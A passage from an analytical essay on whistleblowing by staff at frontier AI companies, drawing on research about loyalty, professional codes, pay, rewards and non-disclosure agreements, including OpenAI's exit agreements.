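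If a company is silent, telling more of its employees won't make a report more likely, but telling a few people who don't share its reasons for silence might. Suppose that 10 outside evaluators also know. Their organization has a separate 50 percent chance of being silent, and if it isn't, each evaluator has a 4 percent chance of reporting. The evaluators raise the chance of a report from 50 to 58 percent, while another 200 employees would leave it at 50. The evaluators add little if they keep quiet for the same reasons as the company's staff.

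### Teams at frontier AI companies

No published study appears to have measured loyalty or the bystander effect in AI teams, so conclusions about those teams have to be inferred from other workplaces. The people who build frontier models often work in small, close groups, are well paid, and may believe that their own company is the responsible one in a dangerous race. Nobody has measured how common that belief is. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over Sam Altman's removal in 2023, but money and social pressure may have mattered as much as loyalty.

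If AI teams behave like federal workgroups, the evaluator is less likely to report a falsified score when a teammate changed it, and more likely to report it when she belongs to a close testing team and the culprit works in the department that wants to release the model. This is a reason to keep testers in a separate team with its own manager. The separation would work less well if the testers were all friends with the developers, as they may be in a small company where people have moved between the two jobs.

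An engineer who reported the reckless training run would be accusing the company's leaders rather than betraying a single colleague. The experiments on rank suggest that having to accuse leaders makes him less willing to report. Hundreds of people may also know about the run, and if the company's researchers talk freely with its executives, each of them can easily assume that someone more senior has already objected. Only a handful may know about the falsified score, so the evaluator should feel more responsible, but the person who changed it could also more easily guess who reported him.

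Employees' belief that their own company is the careful one could encourage or discourage reporting. An engineer who joined because of the company's safety promises may be the first to object when it breaks them, much as the students who identified with their university reported one of their own. But if he thinks a scandal would put a more reckless rival in the lead, he may object only internally and consider it responsible not to tell outsiders. The federal survey doesn't support this, since loyalty didn't predict whether people reported inside or outside, but federal agencies don't have rivals in the same sense.

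If most of a company's staff reason this way, their decisions about reporting are no longer independent, and the company could be one of those where almost no one reports externally. An outsider could mistake the lack of reports for evidence that nothing is wrong. Open letters and public resignations don't rule this out, because general criticism isn't a report of specific wrongdoing.

A company can at least make it harder for employees to assume that someone else has reported a problem. It could require each evaluator to sign the score she measured and confirm that the published score matches it. If the scores differed, she would have to sign a false statement to stay silent, and she couldn't leave the reporting to the six colleagues who had also seen both scores. Brink and colleagues' result on personal responsibility suggests this would help, although nobody seems to have tested it at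 an AI company.

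## Professional identity and the duty to report

An evaluator who must sign her test results is in much the same position as an auditor who signs a company's accounts. People she has never met expect her to object if somebody changes the results. Her profession can affect her decision to object in three ways. Reporting can be part of the job, as it is for an internal auditor. A code or license can require it, as for many nurses and accountants. Or she may care more about the respect of peers elsewhere than about her employer's approval.

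### When reporting is part of the job

Companies pay internal auditors and compliance officers to find and report problems, so some scholars don't count their reports as whistleblowing. Edirisinghe and colleagues, for example, follow Peter Jubb's 1999 definition of whistleblowing as a "non-obligatory" disclosure. Near and Miceli's definition has no such limit, so an auditor's report to the board can count as whistleblowing in one study and as routine work in another. Auditors may have a high reporting rate only because reporting is part of their job.

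Even so, auditors seem to use discretion. *Whistleblowing in Audit Firms* (Taylor and Curtis, 2007) cites evidence that accountants report serious wrongdoing more readily than minor wrongdoing, including a 1991 study of internal auditors by Miceli, Near and Charles Schwenk. It also cites two studies, from 1993 and 2001, in which auditors were more willing to report when they felt personally responsible. If the job description alone determined whether auditors report, neither seriousness nor a personal sense of responsibility should make much difference, although an auditor may be right to leave out trivial errors.

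A professional duty to report usually requires an employee to report only within the company. An auditor who tells the board about a fraud has done what her employer pays her for, even if the board ignores her. Having this duty as part of the job doesn't protect an employee from dismissal either. Sally McDow's company dismissed her from her post as head of compliance. Other employees can also use the existence of a compliance team as an excuse not to report. Nicholls and colleagues list both "role responsibility" and "displacement of responsibility" among the factors that researchers have linked to whistleblowing intentions.

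An evaluator at a frontier AI company reports models' scores as part of her job, so she can report a falsified score in the course of her ordinary work. For an engineer who objects to a reckless training run, reporting isn't part of the job. He is supposed to make the run succeed, and he can easily conclude that judging its risks is the safety team's responsibility.

### Codes and licenses

A professional code can require people to report concerns they might otherwise keep private. The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants requires auditors to report some breaches, such as a job offer from the client they are auditing. Under the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, if someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. This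 rule fits the dispute over the training run quite well, but AI engineers don't need a license and seldom belong to the society.

In the earlier decision rule, an observer reports if p × B + D > q × C. A code may raise D, the felt duty to report. A license can also make silence risky. Let r be the chance that somebody discovers the silence and L the cost of the penalty for it. The observer now reports if

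p × B + D + r × L > q × C

The pessimistic engineer in the first example had 5 points on the left side and 18 on the right. Suppose she held a license worth 150 points to her and saw a 10 percent chance that the licensing board would learn of her silence and take the license away. That would add 15 points to the left side, bringing it to 20, and she would report even though she still expected her managers to ignore her. Without the penalty, her sense of duty would have to rise from 3 points to more than 16 for her to report.

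Nursing has codes, licenses and disciplinary boards, yet many nurses still don't report dangers to patients. In a study published in 2011, Lisa Black surveyed 564 registered nurses in Nevada, and 34 percent said they had known of a condition that could harm a patient and had not reported it. The most common reasons were fear of retaliation (44 percent) and a belief that reporting would have no effect (38 percent), the same two reasons that federal employees give. Some of the 564 had presumably never seen such a condition, so among those who had, the share who didn't report it was probably higher than 34 percent.

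How nurses interpret their professional duty may matter as much as having one. In 2002 Kathryn Ahern and Sally McDonald compared 70 Australian nurses who had reported misconduct with 25 who had seen it but not reported it. Those who reported tended to believe that a nurse is responsible primarily to the patient. Those who didn't tended to believe that a nurse must always follow a doctor's orders and is equally responsible to the patient, the doctor and the employer. The sample is small, and nurses may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had already done. But all 95 belonged to the same profession, so membership alone can't explain why some reported and others didn't.

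The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computer scientists, also has a code. The ACM tells members to report signs of risk that might result in harm, and says they may need to "blow the whistle" if leaders do nothing. It also warns that misguided reports can do harm. The ACM can expel members but can't stop them from working, so r × L is close to zero.

The code doesn't seem to do much for D either. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers hypothetical dilemmas about software, and told some of them to consider the ACM code. Those people answered no differently from the ones who hadn't seen it. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics*, also cite research in which codes of conduct gave developers too little practical guidance. But hypothetical dilemmas can't show how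 a code affects people over a career, and reading a page of principles once is a much weaker treatment than studying a code for exams and license renewals, as accountants do.

### Identification with a profession

People can also follow a profession's standards because they are proud to belong to it. Taylor and Curtis tested this with 120 senior auditors at one international accounting firm. Each auditor read three invented cases in which a supervisor broke the profession's rules. In the first, the supervisor told the auditor to sign off on an unfinished check. In the second, the supervisor personally did some of the audit after receiving a job offer from the client. In the third, the supervisor was driving a car from the stock of the dealership under audit and discouraged the auditor from doing some of the usual checks.

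The auditors rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to report each case, and said how far up the firm they would take it, from telling no one to going as high as necessary. They also rated statements such as "I am proud to tell others that I am an auditor", and said whether they were more committed to the firm or to their colleagues. Taylor and Curtis combined how serious each case seemed with how responsible the auditor felt for reporting it.

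| Factor | Correlation with likelihood of reporting | Correlation with persistence | What it predicted after adjustment for the other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness and felt responsibility | 0.64 | 0.57 | Both |
| Identification with the profession | 0.37 | 0.25 | Likelihood only |
| Commitment to the firm over colleagues | 0.26 | 0.27 | Persistence only |

Before adjustment, an auditor one standard deviation above average in professional identification rated the likelihood of reporting about 7 points higher. Taylor and Curtis conclude that identification with the profession leads an auditor to report, but commitment to the firm determines how far the auditor pursues the report. The journal version, *An examination of the layers of workplace influences in ethical judgments* (2009), reaches the same conclusion.

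The evidence for the part of that conclusion about the firm is thin. The result for persistence barely reached the usual threshold for significance, on a lenient one-sided test. The scale also measured loyalty to the firm relative to loyalty to colleagues, so a high score could reflect devotion to the firm or just indifference to colleagues. Finally, the study covered only reports inside the firm. The same loyalty that leads an auditor to take a concern all the way to the senior partner might keep her from ever calling a regulator.

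Loyalty to the profession may not be enough to make people report wrongdoing unless they have some hope that reporting will lead to action. In another study, *Whistleblowing in public accounting* (Curtis and Taylor, 2009), auditors were more likely to say they would report when they trusted their firm to investigate and act.

Holding a professional job is a poor measure of identification. Miceli and Near's 1988 study of 22 organizations found that observers in professional positions were more likely to report, but a review by Nicholls and colleagues found conflicting results on seniority. One study in the review found the strongest intentions to report among senior staff, while four found stronger intentions among lower-level employees, such as supervisors, than among senior managers. Senior staff may have both more authority and more to lose.

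Anvari, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *The social psychology of whistleblowing*, offer a theory that could explain some of these conflicts. They draw on social identity theory, which holds that people see themselves partly as members of groups and take on those groups' standards. Their model describes when people's identities and power lead them to report wrongdoing in their own group to an outside body. On this view, an employee who thinks of the company as "we" will see an outside report as betrayal, while one who thinks of "we" as everyone who tests AI models honestly will see the person who changed the score as the traitor. The paper organizes earlier findings into a model but doesn't test it, so it doesn't show how often either identity prevails.

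### Scientists who see misconduct

Scientists are a closer match for AI researchers than auditors or nurses are. Many AI researchers trained as scientists and still publish papers, and falsifying a test score is a form of data falsification. *Repairing research integrity* (Titus, Wells and Rhoades, 2008) surveyed US scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health. Of the 2,212 who answered, from 605 institutions, 8.7 percent had seen or had direct evidence of likely misconduct in their own department within the previous three years. Of the 201 incidents they described, about 58 percent had been reported to institutional officials and 37 percent had gone unreported.

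The 58 percent compares well with reporting rates from other workplaces, but it is a share of incidents rather than people, and it includes incidents reported by someone other than the scientists surveyed. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research* (Fanelli, 2009), a review of 21 surveys, found that respondents had themselves reported 24.4 percent of the incidents and that someone else had reported another 33.3 percent. If respondents kept quiet about the latter only because a colleague had already reported them, it would be fairer to exclude those incidents, which would mean respondents reported 24.4 of every 66.7, or 37 percent. Their personal reporting rate was therefore between 24 and 37 percent, toward the low end of the range for ordinary employees.

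This figure is disappointing for a profession with such firm standards on honesty. Titus and colleagues note that the US National Academy of Sciences had declared a shared "obligation to act" on suspected misconduct. A scientist's suspicion can be wrong, and some of those who kept quiet may have settled the matter by talking to the person involved. Still, the obligation evidently failed to persuade many of them to report.

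*US research fraud poll sparks alarm* (Gill, 2008) reports that the survey, scaled up to all researchers with such funding, implied about 2,325 possible cases a year, of which 1,350 were reported to an institution. The federal Office of Research Integrity received about 24 investigation reports a year. Universities presumably cleared many of the accused, and several scientists may have described the same incident. Even so, a gap of more than fifty to one suggests that many cases are lost after someone has reported them.

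Later surveys focus more on how much misconduct scientists see than on how they respond. In *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity* (2023), 11.9 percent of current and former holders of an American science fellowship knew first-hand of a colleague's misconduct. In *Misconduct in research* (2014), half of 129 researchers in a developing country were aware of misconduct at their institution over a five-year period. The second figure is much higher partly because it includes hearsay. The most common source was other researchers, ahead of personal observation.

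Expectations about reporting differ widely. Most of the Norwegian doctoral students in *Scientific dishonesty* (2013) said they would report misconduct, even by their own supervisor. Yet 10 percent of the students thought it acceptable to falsify or fabricate data to speed up publication if they were confident of the finding, so they may not have recognized some misconduct as such. In *Assessing research misconduct in Iran* (2021), by contrast, 73 percent of medical faculty predicted that a typical research coordinator would do nothing if a lead investigator broke the rules. Since 70 percent predicted the same if an ordinary team member broke them, fear of the boss can't fully explain the expected inaction.

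The Iranian survey may also help explain why people stay silent. Respondents who thought their institution dealt effectively with misconduct were more likely to expect it to be reported, while those who knew of actual misconduct were more likely to expect silence. The students were describing themselves and the faculty were describing other people, and most of us think we are braver than our colleagues think we are.

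### What software engineers do with their concerns

Studies of software engineers give more evidence of what happens when a technical employee has a moral objection and no professional body to take it to. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected accounts from 115 software engineers about ethical concerns with systems they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. Seventeen wrote about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. The engineers volunteered because they had such concerns, so the numbers don't measure how common these concerns are in the industry.

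Concerns were much harder to raise or resolve when they called more of the company's purpose into question. One engineer noticed an error in a simulation of construction cranes, and the company investigated at once and corrected the data. The same engineer also objected to rounding off the coordinates of houses, which would have denied some owners flood insurance. He proposed a fix, but the client said she didn't care and his manager threatened to fire him. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and thought the business itself was wrong. He saw no way to raise that because it would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

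On this evidence, the falsified test should be easier to raise than the reckless training run, because the company can correct a score and carry on. But that holds only if managers want the correct score. If the correct score would delay a release, the evaluator's complaint is more like the insurance case than the crane case.

Few of the engineers whom Widder and colleagues describe thought of going to an authority. Instead, they proposed technical fixes, asked for another project, did deliberately poor work or quit. Several argued in terms their managers cared about. One who disliked a facial identification project got it changed to a less intrusive one by pointing out that the team was short of staff. Another refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered. Only one interviewee described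 preparing to go to law enforcement. He asked for documents to take to the FBI, but he never took them there.

Some of them did feel that their work carried a duty. One argued that software engineers can always find another job, so "we have a responsibility to be sticks in the mud about ethics". Others lacked the savings or the secure visa to act on that view. Raising a concern was also lonely, and one engineer felt like an outcast in his office. Another used the staff directory to find like-minded colleagues and start discussion groups, and later said that finding a community in AI ethics had made her feel more grounded. Staff can also act together without a professional body. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 documented collective actions by technology workers.

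*A New Digital Divide* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of a less obviously self-selected group, 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. About 80 percent agreed that developers face ethical issues in their work, and over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. But 74 percent said they would still build a feature that restricted people's freedoms, such as a security tool that could be used for surveillance. The other 26 percent said they would refuse or raise the matter with someone more senior.

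Even the 26 percent may be too high, since the question was hypothetical. But building a lawful security tool is very different from covering up a fraud, and some of the 74 percent may have seen nothing wrong with it. The sample was also not random. Still, the answers give little sign that members of the profession feel bound to refuse. Over 80 percent thought the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced the products they built, so many may think the moral choices are someone else's to make.

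### AI research as a profession

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether they feel a professional duty to disclose danger or deception. The AIWI survey of frontier company staff may include a similar question, but its results have not been published. For now, any answer has to be inferred from how the occupation works.

AI research is hardly a profession by the standards of nursing or accounting. Anyone a company hires can do it, and no board can bar a researcher from the field for hiding a result. Company researchers also lack even the weak oversight that academic scientists have. The Office of Research Integrity covers institutions that receive money from the US health department, so it doesn't cover a company that tests its own model with its own money. An evaluator who finds a falsified score there has no university integrity office to call. If the company hasn't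 released the model, scientists elsewhere can't easily expose the falsification by repeating the test.

AI researchers have strong norms about publishing, and these can clash with an employer's wishes. They build their reputations through papers that other researchers can read and criticize. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Google said she had resigned. Her paper criticized a technology rather than reporting hidden wrongdoing, but she put her field's view of her duty to readers ahead of her managers' wishes.

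Such norms should help more with the falsified test than with the training run. An evaluator who exposes a changed score can expect sympathy from peers at other companies, but an engineer who leaks the plan for a training run may find the field divided over whether he was brave or overreacting.

AI safety researchers also form a community that spans companies, universities and nonprofits. Nathan Labenz consulted friends in it before he went to OpenAI's board, and staff of two rival companies signed the open letter of June 2024. If an evaluator's closest friends and the colleagues she most respects work elsewhere, her employer's disapproval matters less to her. They can also tell her whether what she saw is normal, which helps because many insiders doubt their ability to assess risks.

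But the community could just as well encourage discretion. Its members may think that a leak would reveal dangerous techniques, or that a scandal would hurt the company they consider least bad. Many work for the companies they would have to criticize, hope to work for them, or need access to their models. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger. There is reason for caution about assuming that a shared professional community leads people to report, because scientists also have common standards across institutions, and they reported well under half of the wrongdoing they saw.

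### Staying to persuade

Some researchers join a frontier company because they believe that somebody will build powerful AI and that it should be people who care about safety. For them, the professional duty may be to stay, do the safety work and argue with managers. Researchers who report the company to a regulator risk losing that position, and those who resign give it up.

There is a good case for this view. People who care about an organization can be persistent critics of it, as the auditors' answers suggest. Nicholls and colleagues cite research that describes whistleblowers as mostly high-performing, committed employees who want to protect their organization. Leaving can also achieve nothing. One engineer who had turned down a contract told Widder and colleagues that the company hired someone else, and he wished he had taken the job and done it badly. A safety researcher with ten years'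 experience and the chief executive's trust is harder to replace, and may prevent more harm from inside the company than a regulator could.

"I can do more good from inside" is true at some companies, but a researcher at any company has a motive to believe it, because it lets him keep his job, his friends and a clear conscience. He can also go on believing it indefinitely. If managers reject his argument this year, he can tell himself that he'll have more influence next year. One of Widder's interviewees thought that anyone who hoped to change a company from the top would first have to compromise his ideals "quite heavily" to get there. A researcher who feels equally responsible to the public and to the company's success also has no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. The silent nurses who felt equally responsible to patient, doctor and employer may have had a similar problem.

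An outsider can't tell from a researcher's silence whether he is persuading anyone, but the researcher can check for himself by deciding in advance when he would escalate his objection. He might resolve to take it to the board if his manager rejects it, and to an outside body if the company starts the run without answering him. If he lets three such limits pass without acting, he is probably no longer staying to persuade.

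The argument for staying is much weaker for the evaluator. She and the person who changed the score don't disagree about the future of AI, and leaving wouldn't interrupt a long effort to change anyone's mind. She may still prefer to go to a manager or a board member first, but if they leave the false score in place, by staying at the company she helps make it believable.

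## Pay, job mobility and confidentiality agreements

An engineer who objects to his company's plans can argue or take another job. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). With an offer from a rival company, the engineer has less to fear from an angry manager, and the manager has more reason to listen to him, but he can also leave without telling anyone why. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organization can lose its best critics when it needs them. He argued that loyalty can keep some of them there long enough to complain.

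In the earlier decision rule, a good outside offer lowers C, the cost of retaliation, and should produce more reports. But an offer also makes it easier to quit quietly, an option the rule leaves out. Economists have good evidence that lowering the cost of dismissal to employees leads to more reports, but much less evidence on how often employees who can easily change jobs leave without reporting.

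### What job loss does to reporting

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) counted the safety complaints that employees at individual workplaces filed with the regulator, and found that complaints rose when US unemployment benefits increased sharply. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly for employees. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so many of the extra complaints probably concerned real hazards. The effect appeared mainly at firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. This is consistent with fear of dismissal having kept people quiet.

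This is better evidence than a survey of fears, because the employees filed real complaints and did not choose their state's benefits. But a state that raises benefits may be changing other labor policies too. The complaints were also about workplace safety, and many safety hazards are easier to recognize than a misleading test of an AI model.

A 2013 cut to unemployment benefits in North Carolina gives an idea of the size of the effect. The state's unemployment fund was close to insolvency, so it lowered the maximum weekly payment from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 to 20 weeks. This reduced the most a dismissed worker could collect from about $14,000 to about $7,000. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) studied what happened after the cut to sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal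 agency that enforces discrimination law.

Nobody can count the charges that workers decided not to file, so Dahl and Knepper measured the share of filed charges that had merit. If speaking up becomes riskier, people with weaker or milder cases should drop out first, and that share should rise. After the cut, it rose by 7 percentage points, more than 30 percent above the level in comparison states.

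Suppose that 22 of every 100 charges had merit before the cut and 29 of every 100 did afterwards. If all 22 workers with strong cases still filed, the total must have fallen to about 76, meaning about 24 fewer workers filed. If some workers with strong cases also decided not to file, the drop was larger.

The calculation depends on harassment itself not having changed. If managers behaved worse because their staff found it harder to leave, more charges would have merit even if nobody had stopped reporting. The agency also counts a settlement as a sign of merit, and employers may have become more willing to settle for other reasons. Rising unemployment had a similar but much smaller effect across the country. Each extra percentage point raised the chance that a charge had merit by 0.5 to 0.7 percent.

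Laws against retaliatory dismissal may also help. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that injuries fell substantially after US states barred employers from firing people for whistleblowing or claiming injury compensation. The study attributes 14 percent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to this change. How much of that came from whistleblowing is unclear, because the same rule protected both groups. Still, the study is some evidence that legal protection can work, even though retaliation rates in the federal government stayed flat.

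### Stock options at firms that misreport

Employees who own part of a company can lose money from a report even if nobody finds out who made it. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed in advance and so gain value when the share price rises. Its sample was 663 US firms that shareholders had sued for financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011 (Columbia Business School, 2016).

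These firms granted ordinary employees 14 percent more options while allegedly misreporting, according to Fortune (2017). Over the period of the violation, firms where no employee spoke out gave ordinary employees options on 2.44 percent of their shares on average, compared with 1.37 percent at firms that faced a whistleblower.

Call and his co-authors think that managers used the options to discourage whistleblowing. One co-author, Shivaram Rajgopal, went further, saying that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report. But firms did not grant the options at random. A fast-growing firm may grant more options because it is short of cash, and may also be more tempted to exaggerate its profits. In his published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely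 circumstantial" and asked for research that could rule out other explanations.

The financial motive to stay silent should be much stronger at a frontier AI company. If a firm worth $5 billion grants options on 2.44 percent of its shares to 10,000 employees, each receives options on about $12,000 of stock. An AI researcher may hold $3 million of her company's equity. If news of a falsified safety test cut the company's value by 5 percent, she would lose $150,000, and so would every colleague with the same holding. An anonymous hotline would not protect her from that loss. She may also expect her colleagues to be angrier than at a company where few people own shares.

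### Rewards for reporting

Money can also encourage people to speak. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find who exposed each one. A 2007 version of the paper credited employees with 19 percent of the cases, industry regulators with 16 percent, the media and auditors with 14 percent each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, with 6 percent.

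Some of these employees could expect a reward. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. According to the fraud study's published figures, cited in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020), employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in sectors where the act could apply and 14 percent elsewhere.

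The gap doesn't necessarily mean that rewards nearly tripled employee reporting, because the employees' share also depends on how many frauds other people expose. Suppose employees expose 14 frauds in each of two sectors, while outsiders expose 86 in the first and 20 in the second. The employees' share is then 14 percent in the first sector and 41 percent in the second. Frauds against the government may be harder for journalists and investors to notice.

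A better test comes from rulings by some US appeals courts that raised what whistleblowers could expect to earn under the act. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that whistleblowers filed more lawsuits after these rulings. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, which it would be unlikely to do if the money had mainly attracted worthless claims.

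Butler and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment on rewards for reporting wrongdoing. Participants formed small firms in which a manager could break the law to benefit himself and his employees at the expense of six other participants, who played the public. If an employee reported him, the manager automatically paid a penalty. In some versions reporting cost the employee money, and in others it earned a net gain. Members of the public could sometimes send the employee a smiling or frowning face. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did little to weaken the influence of social approval.

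Rewards can also backfire. *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021) describes a field experiment with 2,040 employees of 151 Afghan schools, where unannounced visits had found about 18 percent of staff absent. Interviewers phoned the employees and asked which colleagues had missed work. Fiorin randomly varied whether employees earned money for each absent colleague they named, and whether the government might see the answers and punish the absentees.

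| Use of the answers | Reported someone, no reward | Reported someone, with reward |
|---|---|---|
| The government might punish absentees | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| Research only | 6.4% | 12.1% |

The same reward encouraged harmless reports but discouraged reports that could hurt a colleague, so the discouraging effect can't be explained simply by the reward being too small. In later interviews, 58 percent of staff approved of unpaid reports of absence, but 69 percent had reservations about paid ones. Rewards discouraged reporting only in schools where most staff objected to them. Paid reports were no less accurate than unpaid ones.

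An evaluator who reports a teammate for changing a test score is in a similar position to the Afghan teachers, and a bounty might make her feel worse about reporting. An engineer who reports his company's leaders has less reason to feel bad, especially if the company pays the penalty. The Afghan rewards also came from a phone survey, whereas a large award under the False Claims Act can make up for a ruined career.

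Beri and Baker found that money had been a motive in 27 percent of their 30 famous cases, although rewards were rarely available. They propose paying AI whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, as the SEC does. The penalties would have to be large, but California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent share would be only $300,000, a tenth of the researcher's $3 million. By contrast, the SEC had paid over $2.2 billion to about 444 people by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. That is about $5 million each on average, though a few very large awards raise the average.

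AI employees may soon have more chances to qualify for an SEC award. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan notes that each would have to describe its risks in a prospectus for investors. An evaluator who knew that a company had misled investors about a safety test could report that to the SEC as a possible securities violation.

### Agreements that restrict speech

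A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids an employee from sharing information the employer treats as confidential. It can protect a trade secret, such as how a company trains its models, but the wording often covers far more. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based only on public facts. Employers often put both in one document, which people sign when they join, leave or settle a dispute.

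Confidentiality agreements, or NDAs, are very common. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) cites a study of 33,000 US workers and 1,800 firms in which 57 percent of workers had an NDA. The share was 41 percent in construction and 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services. An NDA can keep people silent even if no one sues them. One former intern at a technology company described her experiences of racism on a podcast, then remembered her NDA and asked the host to take the episode down.

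California, New Jersey and Illinois limited nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in 2019 and 2020, after the #MeToo movement revealed how companies had used them to hide sexual harassment. California's law covers any unlawful act in the workplace and also applies to older agreements. New Jersey's covers discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Sockin and his co-authors used millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. They checked whether reviews became more negative in industries that use many NDAs than in those that use few, and whether this difference grew more in the three states than elsewhere.

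The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that, in the final version of the study, average ratings fell by about 6 percent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more on their employer's faults but no more on its strengths. They also became less likely to hide identifying details. Ratings fell mainly at companies that already had low ones, as one would expect if the agreements had been hiding bad workplaces.

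Evidence on complaints to government agencies matters more here than evidence on bad reviews, because agencies can act on complaints, but that evidence is weaker. In the 2022 draft, sexual harassment charges rose by 26 percent after the laws changed. But women had begun to file more charges a year earlier, and the rise among women alone was not statistically significant. Inspections that followed safety complaints rose by an estimated 43 percent, but that rise was also not significant, and the pandemic gave workers new things to complain about. However, *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) finds a significant increase in whistleblower-initiated safety inspections in states with such laws.

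News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the laws passed and accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the change in ratings and in how much reviewers hid. Many employees have probably never read a state employment law, and some may still believe that an unenforceable clause binds them. A company that narrows its agreements therefore has to tell people who signed the old ones about the change.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

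OpenAI paid employees partly in equity, which vested, or became theirs to keep, as they stayed at the company. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity that had already vested. Bullock and Arnold point out that the terms would have barred criticism indefinitely, even if it relied only on public information. Vox reported that signers couldn't acknowledge that the agreement existed.

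Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. He risked losing about $2 million, which AIWI gives as 85 percent of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000. He first made his decision public on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people worried about AI. According to a post there, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had been publicly confirmed as released. Nobody outside the company can easily check the figure of 500, but it suggests why outsiders could learn so little from former employees' silence, since some had nothing to criticize and others stood to lose most of their savings.

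His refusal also shows that money doesn't fully predict what employees will do, since anyone who considered only their own finances would have signed. But he is one case, and it's impossible to tell how many of the others would have spoken if signing had been optional.

OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold note that the promise didn't change the law, so another company could still offer similar agreements. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from using contracts to prevent the disclosures it protects. This helps covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, but it doesn't give everyone at a company the right to criticize their employer in public. The proposed AI Whistleblower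 Protection Act would make any waiver of its rights unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues add that the main federal proposals would also ban clauses that force employees to take disputes to private arbitration, where the public can't follow them.

Companies can also deter disclosure without a contract. According to AIWI, anonymous insiders revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and work out who had seen the information. A company has good reason to look for someone who sells its trade secrets, but the same tool could identify an evaluator who told a journalist about a falsified score.

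### The cost of dismissal for an AI researcher

AI researchers seem well placed to speak up, because few people have their skills and rich companies compete to hire them. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. A substantial minority leave within two years, often for a competitor.

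High pay can also discourage people from leaving. In September 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and a year later it was reportedly aiming for a listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, a researcher who received $500,000 of stock at the lower valuation would have about $5 million at the higher one. If most of it hadn't vested, dismissal would cost her far more than her salary. A high retention rate can therefore mean that people trust the company or that they would lose too much money by leaving.

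The next table compares an ordinary employee with an AI researcher who loses her job after reporting wrongdoing. The inputs are invented, except for the unemployment benefits, which follow North Carolina's rules from before its benefit cut.

| | Ordinary employee | Researcher hired by a rival on equal terms | Researcher no frontier company will hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual salary | $60,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
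| Time out of work | 6 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Salary lost in that time | $30,000 | $33,000 | $100,000 |
| Lower salary over the next three years | $18,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Unvested equity lost and not replaced | $0 | $0 | $3,000,000 |
| Unemployment benefits | −$14,000 | −$2,000 | −$7,000 |
| Total cost | $34,000 | $31,000 | $3,393,000 |
| Cost as time at the old salary | 7 months | Under 1 month | 8.5 years |

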